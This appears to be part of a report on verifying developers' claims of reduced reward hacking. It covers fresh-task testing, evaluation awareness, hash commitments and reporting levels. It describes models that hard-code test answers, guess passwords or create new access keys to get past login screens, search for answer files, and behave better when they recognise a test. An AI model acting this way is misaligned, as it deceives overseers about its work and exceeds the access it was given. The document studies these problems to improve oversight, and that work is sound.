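An evaluation that nobody looks at until the model is finished gives the cleanest measurement, but the results come too late to improve that model. Anthropic used what it learned about Sonnet 3.7 to change how it trained the next generation. It trained human reviewers to recognise hacks, closed loopholes, brought the instructions in its environments closer to what the environments rewarded, and made the reward signal more robust. These changes address the causes of hacking and could reduce it on tasks that aren't in any evaluation.

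In a more recent case, Anthropic found by manual review early in the training of Mythos 5.1 that some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. The training therefore rewarded guesses such as "admin123" and, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic then built a test from environments that had not shown this flaw. Every production Claude model tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs.

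Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Other hacks from training, such as searching for answer files, also appeared on new tasks, where Mythos 5.1 hacked in about 15% of runs. Anthropic had checked the environments before using them, but the older models it used for the check were not capable enough to find some of the hacks.

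If hacking learned in training spreads to new tasks, honest behaviour learned in training may spread too. This is an inference, because Anthropic tested whether the hacks spread, not whether the remedy did. The login test also cannot show how much of the password guessing came from the flawed tasks, because every model guessed passwords, which left no unaffected model for comparison. Still, this possibility is a good reason not to treat every reduction that a developer achieved by watching its own evaluation as fake. Such a reduction can also be a general improvement, and fresh tasks can help show whether it is.

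Anthropic has temporarily removed the affected environments from future training and added new ones that discourage hacking. If a later model hacks less on computer-use tasks, a checker should ask how closely the new environments resemble the evaluation.

### Testing on fresh tasks

Outsiders can get tasks that the successor has not practised in three ways:

- Write new tasks of the same design. For the impossible tasks, this means new programming jobs with new defects.
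- Alter known tasks. A checker could keep the structure of Anthropic's published integral problem but change the function, the limits and the wrong expected value. The original has been public since May 2025, so recent models may have met it in training. If the successor hacks more on the altered version and the baseline does not, familiarity is a likely reason.
- Write tasks after the successor's release. These cannot have been in its training, provided that the served model has not changed since.

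The release date is a safer dividing line than the knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's general training data ends, because a developer can add new tasks to the later stages of training between the two. Mythos 5.1, for example, has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on September 1. The checker should also keep the tasks private until both models have attempted them.

To see whether the developer's tasks exaggerate the improvement, the checker compares the two reductions. In this example, the rates on the developer's tasks are the ones Anthropic's judge found for Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and the rates on fresh tasks are invented:

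| | Baseline | Successor | Successor ÷ baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's tasks | 44% | 9% | 0.205 | 80% |
| Fresh tasks | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 50% |

If the 50% reduction on fresh tasks were the general improvement, the successor should hack in 22% of runs on the developer's tasks, half of the baseline's 44%. It hacks in only 9%. Dividing the two ratios gives the size of the unexplained part:

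0.205 ÷ 0.5 = 0.41

The successor's ratio is therefore about 59% lower on the developer's tasks than the general improvement explains.

Like a chained comparison, this figure has a wide margin of error because it combines four measured rates. With 100 independent runs per rate, the 95% interval is 8% to 82%, so the gap is probably real but could be small. With 400 runs per rate, the interval narrows to 39% to 73%. Outsiders usually can't calculate the interval for a secret evaluation unless the developer publishes its counts.

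A gap of this kind is a reason to ask the developer questions. It is not proof that the model trained on the evaluation, because several innocent explanations would produce the same numbers:

| Innocent explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The developer picked tasks that the baseline tended to hack | Select some of the fresh tasks in the same way and see whether the gap shrinks |
| The fresh tasks are harder for the successor, so it has more occasions to cheat | Remove the shortcuts and compare how many tasks it solves honestly in each set |
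| The fresh tasks offer different shortcuts | Compare the reduction for each type of hack |
| The checker used a different judge, prompt or harness | Ask the developer to run the fresh tasks in its own setup |
| The served successor has changed since the developer tested it | Compare its outputs with saved ones, if anybody kept them |
| Chance | Run more tasks, not just more runs per task |

If a checker finds no gap, the improvement extends to tasks the successor had not practised, which is useful for customers to know. The developer may still have used its evaluation in training, since the model could have learned something from the scored tasks that applies more widely.

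### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, its measured hack rate will be too low. New tasks do not remove this problem, because a successor may recognise both the developer's tasks and the checker's as tests, and behave equally well on both but worse in ordinary use.

Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the company's alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. In one conversation, a simulated user kept stating a firm opinion and then switching to the opposite one. The model replied that people do not change their minds that way and that it thought the user was testing it.

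To reduce the effect, Anthropic had a separate copy of Opus 4.1 check each message before the tested model received it, and reject those with obviously unrealistic elements. Evaluation awareness fell by about 25% and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%. The 5% figure covers many kinds of bad behaviour, including helping users do harm, so it does not measure reward hacking specifically.

If hack rates responded the same way, a reported reduction would shrink only modestly. Suppose the baseline hacks in 40% of runs and the successor in 20%, and only the successor recognises tests. A 5% relative rise would bring the successor's rate to 21% and lower the reduction from 50% to 47.5%. But the filter removed only a quarter of the awareness. If removing all of it had four times the effect, the successor's rate would be 24% and the reduction 40%. The true effect could be larger, because the remaining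 awareness may matter more than the part that was easy to filter out.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the improvement in Sonnet 4.5 did not come only from the model recognising tests. Anthropic found that activity inside the model representing being in a test had grown stronger during training and made good behaviour more likely. When Anthropic suppressed this activity, the highest rates of misaligned behaviour were still lower than those of earlier models. Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment through an API because it requires access to the model's internals.

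Programming tasks have a related problem, which Anthropic measured directly in 2026 by looking for training episodes in which Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader although the instructions had not mentioned one. At the start of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, this happened in most long programming episodes. By the end of training, the rate in alignment environments was around 5%.

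Thinking about a grader could raise or lower a model's hack rate. A model that expects hidden tests may write a more general solution, or it may try to guess what the grader checks and satisfy only that. Anthropic believes most of the episodes it flagged did not involve gaming. It also found similar rates of grader awareness in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on matched programming tasks. If both models are equally aware, and awareness affects them equally, much of its effect on the relative reduction cancels out. If one model is much more aware, the measured reduction could be too large or too small.

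Public benchmarks are especially likely to end up in training data, because their tasks and descriptions are online, where a developer's web crawler can collect them. A model may also recognize such a benchmark, because a test that contradicts the task's instructions is unusual in real work. A low hack rate on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than the same rate on private tasks from a real project. A checker who relies on public tasks should at least remove the benchmark's name, replace telltale file names and compare how often each model mentions a test or a grader.

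An evaluator can prepare two versions of each task with the same shortcut, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary work, and assign them to runs at random. If the successor hacks in 10% of the benchmark-like runs and 20% of the realistic ones, while the baseline hacks in 40% of both, the reduction is 75% on the first version and 50% on the second. The 50% figure better predicts how the model will behave for a customer. Splitting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test is less reliable, because Anthropic found more grader awareness in longer programming episodes, and an episode may be longer because the task is hard, which also makes hacking more likely.

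## What reproducible reporting would require

Most of what a checker lacks for Anthropic's 67% and 69% claims would fit on one page of the system card. The rest requires access to transcripts, tasks and the earlier model, or a test by someone other than the developer. A reporting standard could therefore have three levels:

| Level | What the developer provides | What a checker can then do |
|---|---|---|
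| 1. Published details | Text and a file of results without the tasks | Recompute the percentage and its margin of error |
| 2. Controlled access | Transcripts, a sample of tasks, and the baseline for a stated period | Rescore the runs, repeat part of the evaluation and try both models on new tasks |
| 3. Independent run | Both models, for an outside party to test on tasks the developer has not seen | Find out whether the reduction extends beyond the developer's own evaluation |

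Published standards already cover much of level one, but they are voluntary. The main laws, codes and pledges do not clearly require developers to provide evidence for a claimed reduction in reward hacking or to keep the earlier model available.

### Level one: published details

A level-one entry reveals no tasks or training methods, so publishing it carries almost no risk. The entry below for Anthropic's claim is based on the September 2025 edition of the Claude 4 card. "Not disclosed" means the information is missing from the card's chapter on reward hacking.

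| Item | Entry for the Claude 4 claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | On average, Opus 4 hard-codes 67% less than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 hard-codes 69% less |
| Exact snapshots | Final deployed versions of the new models. Dated names: not disclosed |
| Reasoning and sampling settings | Not disclosed |
| Harness and version | Claude Code for the impossible tasks, version not disclosed. Other tasks: not disclosed |
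| Prompts | Anti-hack prompt printed in full. One example of the plain request. Other prompts: not disclosed |
| Choice of tasks | Hack-prone tasks hand-picked because Sonnet 3.7 gamed them. Exact rule: not disclosed |
| Number of tasks and runs | Not disclosed |
| Denominator | Not disclosed |
| Averaging rule | Not disclosed. Comparing the average rates fits the May figures |
| Intervals | Not disclosed |
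| Judge validation | Not disclosed |
| Use in training | Evaluations run throughout training. Hack-prone problems taken from the training distribution. Whether the models trained on the scored problems: not disclosed |
| Change log | Corrected rates listed. Headline not recomputed |

Anthropic must have known most of the missing facts, including the number of tasks and the averaging rule, when it compiled its results. Validating the judge is the main item that might have required new work.

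A level-one entry in the prompts row should list every prompt the developer tried, with its result. Anthropic tested "a number of variants with different prompts" on the impossible tasks, but its table has results for only two conditions. If it picked the anti-hack prompt because it worked best on those tasks, the low rates with that prompt are partly luck and would probably be higher on new tasks.

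A change log is useful only if it also corrects the claims that depend on the corrected figures. In the September edition, Anthropic gave the old and new rates for the anti-hack prompt but only the new ones for the plain request, so readers can't recalculate the original headline figure from that edition alone. In a complete entry, Anthropic would have listed all the old rates, corrected Opus 4's average reduction from 67% to 61%, and withdrawn the suggestion that Opus 4 may be the more steerable model.

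The most valuable addition would be a results file with one line per run. Each line would give the model, a code number for the task, the prompt condition, the judge's label and the results of the visible and hidden tests. The tasks themselves could stay secret. With this file, a checker could try any denominator or averaging rule and resample by task to get a proper confidence interval. A hundred tasks with five runs for each of three models would take 1,500 lines per prompt condition.

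*Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a shared format for evaluation results, with an optional part for individual test items. One reason for the format is that published scores for the same model on the same test can differ widely. For example, reported scores for LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU include 63.7 and 48.8.

### Level two: controlled access

To check whether the judge's labels are right, a checker needs complete transcripts selected at random, because a results file isn't enough to verify them. The Claude 4 card includes transcript excerpts, but Anthropic chose them as illustrations and replaced long stretches with summaries.

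The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already requires developers that sign its safety chapter to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five transcripts show what the tasks look like, but they are far too few to check a rate. According to the judge, Opus 4 hacked in 9% of runs on the hack-prone tasks. At that rate, there is a 62% chance that five random transcripts contain no hacks. About a hundred transcripts per model would be a more useful minimum.

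A checker doesn't need to publish the transcripts or keep copies. The developer can provide them on a secure system under a confidentiality agreement, and can often remove the reasoning first. Without these protections, developers can reasonably object that transcripts expose proprietary methods. A competitor could train its own model on the reasoning, and transcripts from Anthropic's hack-prone problems would reveal part of its training pool.

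When a developer can't publish some details, a trusted intermediary can read them instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes this for details of dangerous-capability tests that would be unsafe to publish. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. The same arrangement would work for trade secrets. Readers would have to trust the intermediary, but they would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

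The second part of level two is a sample of the tasks, with their hidden tests. The checker should choose the sample, because a developer could pick its least controversial tasks. Any task that leaves the company might end up in training data, so the checker should agree not to publish the sample while the evaluation is in use.

The third part is access to the baseline for a stated period. A year from the successor's release would be a reasonable minimum, because errors can take months to emerge. If Anthropic had given 60 days' notice for Sonnet 3.7 on the day it released Claude 4, the model would have become unavailable about two weeks before the corrected hack rates came out on August 5, 2025.

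Old models cost money to serve, but a developer could limit the cost by running the baseline for approved testers for only one week each quarter. It would need to publish the dates in advance and keep the original serving software as well as the weights. If it can't afford to do this for every model, it could do it only for the baselines in its advertised comparisons, because a company has a particular responsibility to keep the comparisons it benefits from testable.

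### Level three: an independent run

At level three, an outside party writes new tasks, runs both models and publishes the result whether or not it supports the claim. Gabor and colleagues did part of this when they ran Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 on EvilGenie, but their problems came from a public collection, so those problems could have been in the models' training data.

The terms of access determine how independent the run is. xAI described the terms it gave to outside testers, whom it did not name, in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary of company practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The longest access lasted more than five weeks, which is long enough to compare two models. xAI also reported that it neither logged nor kept the testers' inputs and outputs, which helps keep new tasks secret. However,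 testers could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their reports, which would allow it to remove an unfavourable hack rate.

The EU Code is stricter on this point. Signatories must have a disclosure procedure that normally limits any delay in publication to 30 business days after they learn of the findings. They also must not train on outside evaluators' test inputs or outputs without permission.

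When a developer claims a reduction, its agreement with the evaluator should cover both models and let the evaluator report the counts, rates and interval without the developer's approval. The developer can check the report for security problems and factual errors, and publish a reply if it disagrees.

### Committing to a task set with a hash

A developer can prove that it has not altered its tasks since a given date without showing them to anyone. It does this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file:

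1. The developer puts the tasks, hidden tests, prompts, harness and judge instructions in one file.
2. It adds a long random string and keeps it secret. Otherwise, someone who guessed the contents of the file could confirm the guess by calculating the hash.
3. It runs the file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.
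4. It publishes the code before the model's release, in a place that records the date and that it cannot edit.
5. When it no longer needs the tasks to be secret, it publishes the file and the random string. Anyone can then recalculate the code and compare.

A match proves only that the file existed when the developer published the code and has not changed since. The developer may still not have run those tasks, may have misreported the results, or may have trained the model on the tasks. A developer could also commit to ten task sets and reveal only the one with the most flattering results. To prevent this, developers should number their commitments publicly and state in the system card which commitment each result belongs to.

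If the developer hashes each task separately, with its own random string, a checker can verify a sample of the tasks. For example, the developer could publish a list of 200 codes, and the checker could pick 20 at random and ask to see those tasks, while the other 180 stay secret. If the developer had swapped or altered 20 of the 200 tasks after publishing the codes, the checker would have an 89% chance of catching at least one.

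Hashes would also help with comparisons between system cards. Anthropic states that its Sonnet 4.5 results use the same impossible problems as the Claude 4 card. If both cards listed the same hash for the problem file, outsiders would have evidence for this without seeing the problems, although only releasing the file would confirm what had been hashed.

Hashing files is routine. Git, the version control system, identifies every saved change by its hash, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, and *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on dates and times, suggests file checksums as an additional check on published artifacts. Those hashes identify files that people already have, but to commit to secret tasks, a developer must publish the hash in advance. Anthropic's chapter on reward hacking doesn't include one.

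Revealing the tasks at the end again creates a risk that later models will train on them. This matters less if the tasks are no longer useful. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% on Anthropic's hack-prone tasks with both scorers, so Anthropic can no longer use that set to measure improvement. It might still want the set to detect any return of hacking, but it could publish half the tasks and keep the rest private.

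### Lodging tasks or weights with a third party

A custodian can hold the tasks so that nobody has to publish them. The process has four steps:

1. The developer or an outside author gives the custodian the tasks and the scorer.
2. The custodian records their hash and stops accepting changes.
3. It runs the baseline and the successor under the same conditions.
4. It publishes the counts and keeps the tasks for the next model.

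This shows that both models faced the same tasks and that the developer didn't choose which results to publish. If an outside author wrote the tasks, the developer also had no chance to train on them before the first run. After that, whether the tasks stay secret depends on where the models run. If the custodian uses the developer's API, every prompt reaches the developer's servers. The custodian can avoid this by running the models on its own hardware, but then it needs the weights.

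The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying this arrangement for other kinds of task in its AI Technology Evaluation programme. It acts as a neutral host and tests models on data that their developers have not seen. According to ExecutiveGov, organisations that contribute a dataset can keep it inaccessible to the other participants. NIST's announcement says that taking part is voluntary and that the first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme does not yet test reward hacking, but a custodian for programming tasks could work similarly.

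Depositing a model's weights with an independent custodian would solve the problem of baselines that can't be tested because they have been retired. The custodian would store an encrypted copy of the old model with its serving software, and run it for approved checks after the developer had withdrawn it. To help show that the copy is the model customers used, the developer would have to publish a hash of the weights while the model was still in service. The hash would prove that the copy matches the file the developer named, but not that the public service ran that file.

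The main objection to giving weights to an outside custodian is security, since anyone who stole a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The EU Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, with an exemption for models less capable than one already freely downloadable. A custodian would need comparable protection, which few research groups could provide. Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights does not involve an outside custodian, so access still depends on the company. For most claims, it would be simpler for the developer to keep the weights and run the baseline under supervision.

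### Hardware attestation

Attestation ties a model's answers to the exact weights and software that produced them. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can prove to outsiders what is running inside it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how it could work for a hosted model:

1. The provider loads the weights and serving configuration into the protected environment.
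2. The hardware produces an attestation report, which links a signing key to that exact configuration.
3. The system signs every answer with the key.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the report with an earlier one.

If the developer published the report from its own evaluation, a checker could confirm months later that the same configuration was still in use. An auditor who had tested a model before release could confirm that customers were getting the same model. The provider would not have to reveal the weights, and it could not pass the check by imitating the old model's answers, because a new configuration would produce a different report.

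The checker still has to trust the provider to set up the environment correctly. Attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. It also does not keep an old model online or provide any information about the tasks or the judge.

Even a routine software update changes the report, whether or not it affects behaviour, and OpenAI's fingerprint codes suggest that a single snapshot can run on dozens of configurations. A developer would need to list the valid reports and explain how they differ, and the checker would still need ordinary behavioural tests to find out whether a difference matters.

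Attestation is also the least ready of the three mechanisms. Ristea and Mavroudis note that large-scale use would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing keys that does not yet exist for AI. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which could show mathematically that a provider used a particular model without revealing anything else about it. Developers can already publish hashes, so they don't need to wait for either technology before improving their reports.

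### Published reporting standards

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers several parts of level one. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the number of test items and runs, measures of uncertainty, and whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders or other automated ones. It also asks whether the developer registered in advance what results would prove its conclusions wrong. The first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend. For reward hacking, it would also need to cover at least the denominator, the averaging rule and any use of the evaluation in training.

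Two standards from 2026 are closer to the subject. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) sets out the minimum to report for software-engineering systems built on language models, including the date and time of the runs, the number of runs, the version of the tasks and a confidence interval for each main result. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which deals directly with comparisons between model versions, evaluators should explain which choices of data, prompts, scoring and settings make the comparison fair, and how uncertainty affects it. An entry that followed both standards would have revealed most of the gaps in Anthropic's table.

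Government guidance is less directly useful. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contains the shared advice of nine countries and the EU, but it excludes tests of how models tend to behave and tests of AI agents, and most reward hacking evaluations are both. Two of its recommendations still apply: using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

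NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft guide with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026, and says adoption is voluntary.

### Laws, codes and pledges

The EU Code comes closest to requiring evidence. Signatories must describe in their report to the AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how scores compare across model versions. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. A signatory that relies on its model being "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model must justify that comparison.

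These duties cover only evaluations relevant to systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models. They would cover a hack rate if the developer used it as evidence about such a risk, but they might not cover a claim that a model writes more honest code. Developers send the evidence to the AI Office, so customers and researchers may never see it.

The Code does not require developers to keep a baseline available. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, including any available reasoning, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This requirement excludes retired models and usually excludes older models still on sale, since they are rarely the most capable.

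In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool and assume that only 5 to 15 companies will have the underlying legal obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that those companies can show compliance without signing the Code. The Commission's powers to request information and access to models began on August 2, 2026. The Commission could in principle use these powers to examine a claimed reduction, but they do not create a standing duty to publish the evidence.

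Ristea and Mavroudis summarise California's SB 53 as requiring developers to assess systemic risks, show that they followed safety standards, and disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to their systems. Under that summary, a developer might have to report that a model had changed, but would not have to keep the old version running or prove that the new one hacks 67% less.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but whether they would help depends on their scope. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy has no reason to recompute a hack rate. If the audit also covers published safety claims, the auditor could ask for the run counts and training records. A developer could still release a successor, advertise a reduction and retire the baseline between two audits. The auditor would then need saved transcripts or a way to restart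 the old model, and an audit requirement alone does not guarantee either.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside the company could answer questions that no outside test can settle, such as whether the model trained on the scored problems or whether the judge's labels affected its rewards. But a pledge to admit evaluators does not commit either company to substantiate a particular percentage or preserve a baseline. The companies could address both by giving evaluators access to the records behind every published comparison, the right to publish a corrected figure, and a say in when the earlier model is retired.
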